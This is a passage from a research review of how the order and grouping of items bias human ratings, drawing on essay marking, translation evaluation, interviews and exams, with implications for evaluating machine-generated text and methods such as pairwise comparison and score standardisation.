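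Eva expected the result from the medical videos to apply to essay-writing too, and education researchers had already found it there. In 1975, Hales and Tokar had college students score the same mediocre essays, placed after good essays for some students and after poor essays for others. The mediocre essays received higher scores after poor ones. At least six more papers on essay marking, published between 1980 and 1997, reported contrast effects.

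The essay-marking experiments are the closest human parallel to rating machine-written stories. A marker reads a page of prose, weighs its language against its content and gives it a number, which is much more like judging a story than judging the colour of a dot. Hales and Tokar's readers were students. Experienced teachers' ratings might have shifted less, although those of the senior doctors in the video experiments did not.

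In 1984, Hughes and Keeling tested whether giving raters model essays, which work as anchor items, would reduce contrast effects. The effects "persisted despite the use of model essays during scoring", according to a bibliography entry quoted in *Research*, a blog post for English teachers by RayS (2011). The entry gives no figures, so the model essays may have weakened the effects without removing them. Anchor items also did not keep scores steady in Zieliński's audio tests.

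Gibberish might still affect a marker differently from a weak essay. A student who writes badly is usually trying to make a point, so the marker can look for it. With gibberish, the marker may give up looking, which would favour assimilation.

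## Order effects and drift in real rating campaigns

In the essay and video experiments, researchers chose which items came first. Nobody does this in an ordinary rating campaign, but the organisers usually keep every score and its position in the sequence. If the order was random, an item's quality is unrelated to that of the item before it, so researchers can check whether one score influences the next.

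The simplest check for order effects is to correlate each score with the one before it, but Kramer's diving study shows how this can mislead. Over a whole event, judges' scores correlated positively with their previous scores (0.04 to 0.29), which looks like assimilation. But divers attempt harder dives in the later rounds and make more mistakes, so high scores cluster early and low scores late. Within single rounds, the correlation was negative in six of the eight events, between −0.19 and −0.36, and about zero in the other two.

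The negative correlations are weaker evidence of contrast than they seem. The same eight pairs dived in the same order every round, and Kramer did not adjust for how good each pair was. If a strong pair followed a weak one, all eleven judges would give a high score after a low one in every round, even without any bias. The correlation between adjacent scores in a sequence of eight also averages about −0.14 when the order is random, because most of the scores that could come next to a high one are lower.

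### Holding an item's quality fixed

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, avoided the first of these problems by adding the item's own quality to the calculation:

Yᵢ,ₜ = β₀ + β₁Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂Gold + η

Yᵢ,ₜ is the score that rater i gives the item at position t, and Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is that rater's previous score. Gold is the item's quality according to experts or the average of many raters, β₀ is a constant and η is random error. β₁ is the number of extra points an item of the same quality gets when the previous score was one point higher. A positive β₁ suggests assimilation or anchoring, and a negative one suggests contrast.

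Mathur and colleagues' largest dataset came from crowdworkers who rated Spanish–English translations on a 100-point slider that started in the middle. At least 15 people rated each of the 12 batches of 100 translations. The researchers standardised each worker's scores before fitting the equation.

| Value of β₁ | Reliable workers | Moderately reliable workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
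| Whole batch | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.192 |
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

Scores moved towards the previous score, most strongly among workers who had failed the quality checks. The effect faded over the batch for the other workers, perhaps because they were settling on a way to use the scale. It did not fade for those who had failed, which would make sense if they were never trying to judge the translations properly.

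Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a low score than after a high one, which is 4.5 points out of 100 for a worker whose scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the batch in the same order and their errors did not cancel out.

The gap of 0.18 is larger than the equation suggests. The lowest and highest thirds of a set of standardised scores are typically about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a β₁ of 0.03 predicts a gap of roughly 0.07. The observed gap may be inflated because the comparison of low and high predecessors did not adjust for the translations' own quality, and in 12 fixed orders some good translations may have followed other good ones by chance. β₁ may also be too low. Gold was the average score from workers who had seen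 each translation after the same predecessor, so adjusting for it also removes some of the effect.

This kind of bias hardly affects a comparison of translation systems, because each system's output appears after good and bad translations about equally often. It does affect the scores of individual translations, which researchers use to train automatic metrics. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a different random order, so that averaging their scores can remove the bias.

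They found the opposite sign in two yes/no tasks. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events happened first in the second. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, β₁ was −0.169 in the first task and −0.567 in the second, which means the odds of a given answer were 16% and 43% lower if the worker had just given it.

That could be contrast, but it could also be the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of identical outcomes is due to end. Someone who has answered "yes" four times may start to look for a "no". These questions also had correct answers, so a worker could not become more lenient in the way a story rater can. In a fourth dataset, where people rated the emotions in news headlines from 0 to 100, the researchers found no significant effect for any single emotion. Six other ratings came between each anger rating and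 the next, which may have stopped one from affecting the other. With only 1,000 ratings per emotion, the analysis may also have missed an effect.

### Damaged sentences in a shared document

The translations in that dataset were unrelated sentences. Since 2019, many raters at WMT, the translation competition, have instead scored the sentences of a document in order. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, realised that the competition's control items had accidentally created an experiment. The organisers took documents that a rater was already scoring, replaced a run of words in some sentences with unrelated text, and gave the rater the damaged version as well. The rater therefore scored each undamaged sentence twice, once in the original document and once alongside damaged sentences.

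In the 2022 data, undamaged sentences that came after at least one damaged sentence scored 1.9 points lower out of 100 than the same sentences did in the intact document (8,924 pairs of scores). Undamaged sentences that came before any damage scored 0.26 points higher (2,378 pairs), which shows that scoring a sentence again does not by itself lower the score.

The most common change was zero in both groups, so the average comes from larger drops in a minority of cases. In one English–German document, a sentence that had scored 100 in the intact version scored 67 when it came directly after three damaged sentences. Three undamaged sentences further down, with more damaged sentences around them, scored within a point of their original scores.

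Knowles and Lo found the same pattern in the 2019 and 2020 data but not in 2021. In 2022 it appeared in every language pair except English–Japanese. The effect in 2019 and 2020 is a little surprising because the organisers had also mixed human translations into the control documents, which should have placed some sentences among better translations.

Assimilation is more likely when sentences share a document, because the quality of one sentence partly depends on the others. If the damaged sentence no longer mentions the surgeon, "she" in the next sentence refers to nobody, and a rater can fairly take off a few points. Some of the 1.9 points may therefore reflect a real loss of quality in context.

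The rater can also reasonably assume that one system translated the whole document, so in Bless and Schwarz's terms, the damaged sentence becomes part of the rater's impression of the target. Raters scored the damaged sentences close to 0, far below ordinary poor translations, and Knowles and Lo suggest that such bad errors may have lowered raters' opinion of the system or the nearby sentences. They compare this to how people lose trust in a translation program after seeing it fail.

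Competition organisers can avoid part of the problem by excluding the repeated sentences from the systems' totals. Otherwise, a system loses points because the organisers happened to choose its documents to damage.

### Essays and interviews

Marking records from a large examination also show assimilation, although the essays came from different people. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 146,727 scores that 88 markers gave to randomly assigned English essays in a Chinese university entrance examination. Essays with four high scores (16 or more out of 20) among the marker's previous nine scores got about 0.6 points more than essays with only one, after adjustment for the students' results elsewhere in the test.

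This assimilation is the reverse of the contrast in Hales and Tokar's essay experiment. Zhao and colleagues suggest that professional marking is partly automatic, and that tired markers facing thousands of essays on one topic have little energy to notice differences. Assimilation was weaker among experienced markers and among those whose scores more often agreed with their colleagues'.

However, changes in a marker's strictness could produce this link even if no score influenced the next, as in Huang and colleagues' face experiment. The analysis adjusted for each marker's average over the five days but not for changes during that period. A link that extends over nine essays seems to fit slow changes in strictness at least as well as it fits anchoring on the previous score.

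Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, avoided this problem by measuring the previous candidate's quality with independent assessments from two other evaluators, which the current evaluator's passing mood could not affect. They studied about 29,000 interviews for a German student grant and 8,000 at a consulting company, where candidates met evaluators in a nearly random order.

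Interviewers showed a contrast effect, rating candidates lower when the previous candidate was better. In the grant interviews, an increase in the previous candidate's measured quality lowered the next candidate's rating by 25% as much as an equal drop in the next candidate's own quality. In the company's interviews, the figure was 45%. The other candidates in the sequence also had a contrast effect, but the previous candidate's influence was about three times that of an average one. After a "yes" vote, the next candidate was about 15% less likely to get a "yes" in the grant process and 40% less likely at the company.

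The previous candidate's influence weakened as evaluators met more people and was smaller after longer breaks. The first finding may explain why the effect was stronger at the company, where evaluators typically saw three candidates in a day, than in the grant process, where they saw twelve over a weekend. Interviewers judge people in conversation, so the numbers may not apply to stories, but the design is a good model for analysing story ratings.

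### Examiners who change as they work

Drift is hard to measure in examination records because the candidates may change too. Students might warm up as they move from one task to the next, which would raise their scores even if every examiner stayed equally strict. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by using films in a real clinical examination at Keele University in England. Examiners scored third-year medical students on a scale from 6 to 27 points, and scored filmed performances on a tablet between live students. Some examiners saw a film early in their session, and others saw the same film late.

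The films averaged 19.9 points when they were among the first eight performances and 18.6 when they came later. Since the performances were identical, the examiners must have become stricter. The difference is small compared with the usual spread of scores (*d* = 0.35), but 24% of the performances in the examination were close enough to the pass mark for a change of 1.3 points to affect the result.

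The live examination gives less support for drift than the films do. Scores fell by 0.06 points with each place in the sequence, which was not statistically significant. Over eight places that adds up to about half a point, less than half the decline in the films, so the films may overstate the drift.

The same study found no contrast effect. Films scored 19.5 on average after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones, a difference that is not significant and is in the opposite direction to contrast. Across the whole examination, each extra point in the average score of the preceding three students lowered the next score by 0.016 points, with a margin of error of about 0.08. If that margin is right, three preceding students who were each three points weaker would raise the next score by at most about 0.3 points.

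Yeates and colleagues offer several reasons why the contrast effect seen in the scripted-video experiments did not appear. The examiners had prompts written for each task, knew the correct diagnosis and had trained together months earlier. The students also differed less than the doctors in the scripted videos. When examiners were counted as having just seen weaker students, those students' average was below the pass mark in only 36% of cases. The detailed criteria are a less convincing explanation, because the examiners still varied widely in strictness.

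Measuring the previous students by the same examiner's scores may also have hidden some contrast. Changes in the examiner's strictness would again link the scores positively, which could cancel a negative link due to contrast.

Earlier examination studies differ on the direction of drift. Yeates and colleagues describe a ten-station practice examination in which scores rose by 0.88% per station, so a trainee scored almost 9% higher at a station visited last than at one visited first. In another third-year examination, scores fell by 0.14% per station, and the last group scored 3.27% below the first. A third study, of nurses who had qualified abroad, found no general trend. Scores declined at only one of its twelve stations, possibly because of a single examiner. None of the three studies used fixed performances, so the trends may partly reflect changes in the candidates.

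#### Coursework and tweets

*30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) examines university coursework marks from Canvas, a program through which students hand in work and teachers grade it. The assignments a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. Comments on later work were also more negative and less polite.

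Differences between students with early and late surnames probably don't explain the drop, although Canvas lists students alphabetically by default. Scores also fell when graders worked in a nearly random order, and when some graders worked from Z to A, students with early surnames lost marks instead.

Students whose work came late in the grading order requested regrades more often, even after adjustment for their score. Pei and colleagues conclude that the later marks were less accurate as well as stricter. However, they inferred the grading order from the time each mark was last changed. Revising a mark after a complaint therefore moved the assignment to the end of the order, which could explain some of this result.

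Raters can also become less critical. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 people who each marked hate speech and offensive language in a batch of 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect boredom or fatigue, since raters who stop reading carefully will miss things.

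Getting used to offensive language would produce the same trend. Raters labelled more than half of the tweets offensive, presumably a higher share than most of them see in daily life, and adaptation-level theory predicts that their idea of a normal tweet would shift. This explanation is close to the original claim about incoherent stories, but the data can't separate it from fatigue. Comparing the results with batches that contained few offensive tweets could separate the two, because only fatigue should reduce the number of offensive labels there.

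The trend is also less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. The tests seem to treat all 44,550 labels as independent, but the labels cover only 3,000 tweets, and everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. The later positions may have contained slightly milder tweets by chance.

Some raters notice such changes in themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator rescoring texts for subjectivity reported that several very subjective texts in a row made them more sensitive to objectivity, so they gave the next texts lower scores. The annotator is describing a contrast effect, but one person's impression is little evidence of how common the effect is.

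### Why the signs differ

| Records | What people rated | Direction | How researchers measured the previous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | Unrelated translations | Assimilation | The rater's own previous score |
| Zhao and colleagues | Exam essays | Assimilation | The marker's own previous nine scores |
| Knowles and Lo | Sentences in one document | Assimilation | Deliberate damage |
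| Radbruch and Schiprowski | Interview candidates | Contrast | Other evaluators' ratings |
| Yeates and colleagues | Medical students | No clear effect | The examiner's own previous scores |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each study measured the previous item (last column). Huang and colleagues found that ratings of faces moved towards the previous score but away from the previous face. A regression that includes only the rater's previous score mixes those two influences, and changes in the rater's strictness push the result further towards assimilation. An independent measure of the previous item removes the effect of those changes. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the interviewers' votes also moved away from their own previous votes.

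The last item can also affect a rating differently from the batch as a whole. Mathur and colleagues standardised each worker's scores before analysing them, which would have removed any overall increase in generosity caused by a poor batch. Their result is therefore compatible with contrast across the whole batch, and Petrov and Anderson's memory model produces both this contrast and the effect of the last item together.

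Whether the items belong together also seems to matter. Sentences in one document share an author and a meaning, and damage to one lowered the scores of others. Interview candidates are separate people, and their ratings showed contrast. Similarity alone does not lead to assimilation, although Mussweiler's model would suggest that it does. Radbruch and Schiprowski found *stronger* contrast when consecutive candidates had the same gender or a similar field of study. They argue that a similar candidate comes to mind more easily and so becomes the standard for the next one. Similar candidates are easy to compare, but they are not parts of a whole as sentences in a document are.

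Vague criteria leave more room for other items to influence a score. The translation workers had almost no guidance and showed anchoring, which faded as they gained practice. The Keele examiners had detailed criteria and showed no contrast. But the consulting company's interviewers, who had professional training and rated candidates on several defined skills, showed more contrast than the grant evaluators, only about half of whom had taken a two-day training course.

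Large quality differences probably make any effect easier to detect, which would help explain why contrast appeared with the scripted medical videos but not at Keele. But they do not determine the effect's direction, since the damaged translations were about as bad as a translation can be and they lowered the scores of the sentences that followed.

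## Rating items side by side or one at a time

An interviewer who compares a candidate with the previous one relies on memory. In side-by-side rating, people see the items together on the screen, which also changes which qualities they consider.

### What people can judge without a comparison

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 if it was the new-looking one and $20 if it was the torn one. Students who saw both offered more for the torn one. The difference between the two single-dictionary groups could be chance, but the reversal between separate and side-by-side judgements was highly significant.

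Psychologists call rating items one at a time *separate evaluation* and rating them side by side *joint evaluation*. Hsee's *evaluability hypothesis* is that attributes people cannot judge without a comparison count for more in joint evaluation, while those that are easy to judge alone count for relatively less. For example, few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Preferences can therefore reverse between separate and joint evaluation if one option is better on the hard attribute and the other on the easy one.

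Hsee tested this by making a hard attribute easier to judge. Students said what they would pay for two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Most of them had no idea whether 0.01% distortion was good or bad. Some students also learned that players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

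| | Better sound, holds 5 discs | Worse sound, holds 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both players, no range given | $228 | $204 |
| Saw one player, no range given | $212 | $256 |
| Saw both players, range given | $222 | $186 |
| Saw one player, range given | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once students knew the range, which took one sentence to explain. A second player on the screen had helped them mainly by showing what a good or bad value looked like.

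In another experiment by Hsee and colleagues, 294 students rated an applicant's potential from a single score on an unfamiliar test. Students who knew nothing about the test gave average ratings between 5.1 and 5.8 out of 10, whether the score was 1,100 or 1,400. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages ranged from 3.0 to 8.3.

This offers another explanation for why human and GPT-2 stories received similar scores in the 2021 story study when workers saw only one kind. Workers who rated just one or two stories may have given middling scores because they didn't know what range to expect, not because they had become more generous. The explanation works better for some attributes than others. Readers should notice when a story forgets its own characters, as they would notice a torn cover, without needing a comparison. How closely a story should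 follow its prompt is more like the number of entries, which is harder to judge alone, and relevance was the attribute on which the gap widened most. But nobody measured how easy each attribute was to judge.

Hsee and colleagues describe the two modes as ends of a continuum. Rating items one at a time falls somewhere between them, because the rater may remember earlier items.

### The case for each design

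Joint evaluation can prevent clear mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that, in separate evaluation, people valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled small cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled large one. They also valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options together. A reader rating stories one at a time could similarly score a story below a shorter one because of one clumsy paragraph, even if the longer story contains everything good in the shorter one and more.

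Separate evaluation has the advantage of resembling ordinary use. Hsee and colleagues describe a shopper choosing between two equally expensive pairs of loudspeakers, one handsome and the other ugly but slightly better-sounding. In the shop the difference in sound is obvious, so the shopper buys the ugly pair. At home the shopper has no other pair to compare the sound with, but still notices that the speakers are ugly.

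People who use a chatbot or read a translated manual usually see only one output, as raters do when they judge items one at a time. If side-by-side raters reward a difference that ordinary readers wouldn't notice, their scores predict readers' satisfaction poorly. But some differences matter even if readers miss them. A summary of a medicine leaflet that omits a side effect may read well alone, but comparing it with a summary that includes the side effect would reveal the omission.

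Hsee and colleagues therefore base the choice of mode on the purpose of the evaluation. Joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively best option, while separate evaluation may be better for predicting how people will experience an option they use without comparing it to others. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues more cautiously that the reversals do not settle whether either mode is reliable.

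### One to four translations on a screen

Zouhar and colleagues tested how many outputs a rater should see at once. They used 97 passages from 38 English documents, including news, screenshots of social media posts and narrated videos. Nine machine translation systems and a professional human translator translated the passages into Japanese. Professional translators then marked the errors in each version and scored it from 0 to 100, with one to four versions on screen at a time. Two of the versions were duplicates, which showed whether a rater would score the same translation the same way twice.

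The last two rows of the table are calculations from the systems' published averages.

| Versions per screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per passage | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Disagreement between raters, in points | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Raters' disagreement with themselves, in points | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Errors marked per passage | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
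| Average score of the ten systems | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Gap between best and worst system | 22.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 16.5 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three versions per screen, which cut the time by 31% and reduced disagreement between raters by three points. Much of the saving presumably comes from reading the source text once instead of three times. For news passages, rating three versions together took about half as long per version as rating one alone, but for social media posts it saved no time (55.7 seconds against 55.4).

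The gain in quality is less clear. Raters agreed with themselves no better with three versions per screen than with one, and worse with two. The match between rankings based on part of the data and the full ranking rose only from 0.80 with one version to 0.81 with three, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the drop in disagreement between raters might have occurred because all the scores were closer together, which leaves fewer points between any two raters' scores. That can't be the whole explanation, since showing two or four versions narrowed the gap between systems at least as much but reduced disagreement by only one point.

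#### Higher scores and fewer errors

Every system scored 1.6 to 6.5 points higher with three versions on the screen than with one, and the weakest system gained the most. The human translator rose from fifth place to third, overtaking two systems that had been ahead by up to one point. A researcher comparing those two systems with a professional would reach a different conclusion from each layout.

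Hsee and Leclerc (1998), in *Will Products Look More Attractive When Presented Separately or Together?*, found a similar narrowing with products. Joint evaluation made attractive products less appealing and unattractive ones more appealing. The resemblance is only partial, since the best translations gained too, and the products in each pair were of comparable quality.

The raters also marked fewer errors when they saw several versions. Zouhar and colleagues had expected the reverse because they thought finding a mistake in one translation would help a rater find it in another. The error counts fit two explanations. Raters may have stopped marking trivial errors once they saw that every version had some, which would be a change in their standards. Or they may have read each version less carefully, which would also explain the time saved.

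In the 2021 story study, showing the two kinds of story together lowered the GPT-2 scores and widened the gap. The translators' results may have gone the other way partly because those who saw one version per screen still saw every version of the document in turn, and could go back and change their scores. Only the display differed between the translators' conditions, whereas the story study changed both the display and the batch. If display alone does not widen gaps, the change of batch becomes a more likely cause of the wider gap in the story study.

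That inference is tentative, because the studies also differed in their raters, texts and scales. In addition, none of the translation systems was incoherent. The lowest average score was 58, near the top of the band for translations that are usable after substantial revision, so the experiment shows little about how raters judge translations displayed beside gibberish.

#### The influence of the neighbours

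Zouhar and colleagues also compared the scores a system received when shown next to stronger versions with those it received next to weaker ones. Stronger neighbours lowered a score by 0.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the number of versions and on whether the researchers used the best neighbour or the average one. All six estimates are consistent with a contrast effect, but the effect is small compared with most differences between systems. Since the researchers assigned versions to screens at random, it should affect all the systems about equally.

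The true effect could be larger than the measured one. Zouhar and colleagues seem to have judged how strong the neighbours were by the scores they received. If so, a rater in a generous mood would have scored both the target and its neighbours higher, hiding some of the contrast.

With three versions per screen, the scores of two versions of a passage also differed less if they shared a screen (12.9 points on average) than if they did not (17.8 points). The researchers interpret this as better consistency. A rater's strictness probably varies a little from screen to screen, which would not affect the difference between scores given on the same screen. But raters may also be reluctant to score versions on the same screen differently, which would be assimilation and would hide real differences.

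### Marking errors in two translations at once

Raters who mark errors without giving a score don't have to decide what a 66 means, which removes one part of the calibration problem. They still have to decide what counts as an error and how serious it is. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested whether showing raters a second translation makes those decisions more consistent. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three formats: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors.

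Two translations of a sentence often share an error, and a fair rater should mark it in both. When the translators doing the rating saw one translation at a time, they marked shared errors the same way only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. These figures rose to 68% and 79% when they saw the translations side by side.

They also rose, to 47% and 64%, for pairs of translations that the raters had never seen together. Song and colleagues suggest that rating translations side by side sharpened the raters' own standards. However, the raters did the isolated marking in 2023 and the other two tasks in 2024, after another year of practice and having already marked the same translations. The difference between pairs seen together and pairs seen apart is a safer estimate of the display's own effect. It is 21 percentage points for Chinese–English and 15 for English–German.

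There was a smaller improvement in translators' agreement on which version was better. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. Raters also marked more major errors of meaning in the Chinese–English translations when they worked side by side, including many that the same raters had not marked when they saw one translation at a time. The opposite happened in the Japanese experiment. Song and colleagues' raters had only two versions to read and no overall score to give, which may have left them more attention for the errors.

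A version of GPT-4 appeared in two different pairs and got almost the same standardised score in both (−0.29 and −0.31, where lower is better). Song and colleagues conclude that side-by-side marking does not distort a system's absolute score. But the two systems GPT-4 was paired with were almost equally good (−0.35 and −0.32), so the comparison hardly tests for contrast effects. Standardising the scores would also have removed any general rise or fall in leniency.

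#### RankME

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) combines side-by-side rating with a scale that has no upper limit. The rater sees a reference sentence with a fixed number, say 100, and gives 200 to a sentence that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good. This technique comes from psychology and is called *magnitude estimation*. In RankME the rater scores all the systems' sentences together, so the numbers also rank them.

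Novikova and colleagues had crowdworkers use three formats to judge 100 sentences from each of three systems. The table shows how well the workers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation, one at a time | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

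Only the difference between the second and third columns shows the benefit of side-by-side rating, and for overall quality that benefit is smaller than the benefit of changing the scale. The workers who produced these figures judged one attribute per task, which mattered far more than seeing the sentences together. When workers judged all three attributes in one task, agreement on overall quality under RankME was just 0.10.

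### How averaging can reverse a preference

A rater whose opinions never change can still produce a misleading average on a five-point scale. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding opinions to whole numbers can give the worse system the higher average.

Suppose a reader privately thinks that system X's two stories are worth 3.4 each, and that system Y's are worth 2.6 and 3.6. X is better on average, by 3.4 to 3.1. On the five-point scale, X's stories get a 3 and a 3, while Y's get a 3 and a 4, so Y wins by 3.5 to 3.0. (The proof has the reader always round up, but ordinary rounding works too.)

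The reversal can happen only when the systems are less than a point apart, as they often are when a new system slightly improves on an old one. Over hundreds of varied stories, most rounding errors should cancel out, unless one system's stories tend to fall just below a boundary and the other's just above it.

Scale calibration determines those boundaries. If some gibberish in the batch lowers the reader's threshold for a 4 from 3.5 to 3.3, both of X's stories get a 4 and X now wins by 4.0 to 3.5, even though the reader's opinion of the four stories has not changed.

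A 100-point slider avoids most of the rounding, but some raters are still stricter than others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on an earlier proof that researchers can average raters' scores if all raters agree on the best and worst possible texts and give them the same top and bottom scores. Reference translations might bring translators close to meeting these conditions, but story readers have no agreed best story.

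### Choosing between two

Pairwise choice gives up the scale, and researchers usually turn the choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each system has a strength s, and the probability that system i beats system j is

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A computer program finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses. The second form of the formula shows that only the difference between the two strengths matters, so a shift common to both items cancels out. If X has a strength of 1 and Y has 0, X should win 73% of the time. If a run of gibberish makes both look better by 2 points, their strengths become 3 and 2, and X should still win 73% of the time.

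Comparing items side by side does not cancel out an unequal shift. Range–frequency theory predicts that seeing gibberish raises ratings of weaker texts more than ratings of stronger ones. If this reflects how good the texts seem to the rater, and not just how the rater uses the numbers, it should affect choices too. Suppose the perceived difference between X and Y falls from 1 to 0.3. X then wins only 57% of the time, and a researcher needs many more comparisons to be confident that X is better.

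#### What the choices leave out

Side-by-side comparison gives this protection but doesn't measure absolute quality. Two poor systems can have the same 73–27 preference split as two excellent ones. This was one reason WMT replaced ranking with direct assessment, after a 2016 trial in which the two methods ordered the systems in much the same way.

By the formula, a system of strength 0 beats one of strength −2 in 88% of comparisons and one of strength 2 in 12%. Fitting the strengths corrects for some systems facing stronger opponents than others, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the systems and a single number can describe each one.

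The second condition can easily fail. A system might write a slightly better story than its rival 60% of the time and produce gibberish the other 40%. It would win most of its comparisons, but many people would rather use the rival. On a five-point scale, raters would at least give the gibberish a 1.

Pairwise choice also requires many more comparisons as the number of systems grows, since ten systems make 45 pairs and 21 make 210. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a 2017 competition between 21 systems that turn data into sentences. The organisers used RankME and showed workers five randomly chosen outputs at a time, which gives ten comparisons per screen. In the original RankME experiment, a ranking based only on which sentence won each comparison matched the ranking based on the full scores, but this was an easy test with three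 systems.

### When the same texts get both ratings and choices

People's ratings of individual texts often don't match their choices between them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people rated pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the winner of each pair with the winner when the same answers were rated one at a time. The results were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper attributes this to people paying attention to different qualities when they see a second answer, which is close to Hsee's hypothesis.

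Ordinary noise could account for much of the 58% disagreement, especially if the answers were similar in quality. Ties probably matter too. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, two unrelated sets of verdicts would disagree on 67% of pairs, so 58% suggests that at least one set of ratings contained little stable information about which answer was better.

The translation experiment by Song and colleagues helps separate the effect of the display from the effect of the question. Averaged over the two language pairs, error marking agreed with pairwise choice on 55% of the sentence pairs when raters saw one translation at a time, and on 63% when they saw two side by side. The two kinds of error marking agreed with each other on only 64%, although only the display differed. The change of question therefore accounts for only part of the disagreement between pairwise choice and marking errors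 one translation at a time.

Results for whole systems were much more stable. All three formats gave the same winner in each of the five Chinese–English pairs and in four of the five English–German pairs. In the fifth, the system that won under pairwise choice had no significant lead. Most of the disagreement about single sentences seems to average out. Song and colleagues estimate that pairwise choice costs about a third less than error marking. However, the translators called 16% to 19% of pairs a tie when choosing between translations, compared with about 7% when they marked errors one translation at a time.

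Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found a larger difference at the level of systems. Ninety crowdworkers read stories by a human writer and four sizes of GPT-3, scored them from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one writer was better than another. The researchers expected each model to beat the next smaller one, and the human to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest.

The estimates matched all five expectations, but the averaged scores matched only two. The scores put the larger model ahead in all three comparisons between neighbouring sizes, but two of those leads were not statistically significant. They also put the largest model significantly ahead of the human writer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the scores misrepresented the workers' preferences. They also argue that too little data was not the problem because the tests had almost full statistical power, but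 such high power is hard to reconcile with the two leads that were not significant.

Under both methods, the workers saw the human story and all four models' stories for the same prompts, so a difference in batches can't explain the different results. Scoring each story is a different task from judging the writers as a whole, and a worker who found one writer reliably better might still have given most of both writers' stories a 4.

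## Correcting ratings for differences between batches

Researchers who need scores, not just preferences, usually try to correct them afterwards. They routinely standardise each rater's scores, but this can create a difference between batches that was not in the rater's original scores.

Suppose a rater gives a text 80 out of 100 in a batch of good texts, where their scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10. The text's z-score is (80 − 80) / 10 = 0. The rater also gives the same text 80 in a half-incoherent batch, where their scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 35. There its z-score is (80 − 50) / 35 = 0.86. The rater gave the same score both times, but the standardised scores look like a large contrast effect. A better text that got 88 in the good batch has a z-score of 0.8, so it ranks below the text that got 80 in the half-incoherent batch.

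Standardising does remove genuine changes in leniency. Say that the rater's score in some batch is a + kq, where q is the text's quality, and a and k describe how the rater is using the scale at the time. If quality in the batch averages m with a standard deviation of s, then

z = ((a + kq) − (a + km)) / ks = (q − m) / s

a and k cancel out, so it doesn't matter how lenient the batch made the rater. But m and s, which describe the other texts, remain. The calculation therefore replaces the rater's contrast effect with an arithmetical one, which disappears only if every batch has the same average quality and spread.

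### Different raters or different texts

Standardising each rater's scores treats the whole difference between two raters' averages as a difference in strictness. This is correct if both raters read the same texts. Otherwise it also removes real differences in quality, which raises the scores of a system whose output landed in poor batches.

Organisers of the WMT translation competition have sometimes standardised each batch separately and sometimes pooled all of a rater's batches. Pooling is safer for a rater who completes twenty batches, because the good and bad batches tend to average out, but it makes no difference for a rater who completes only one.

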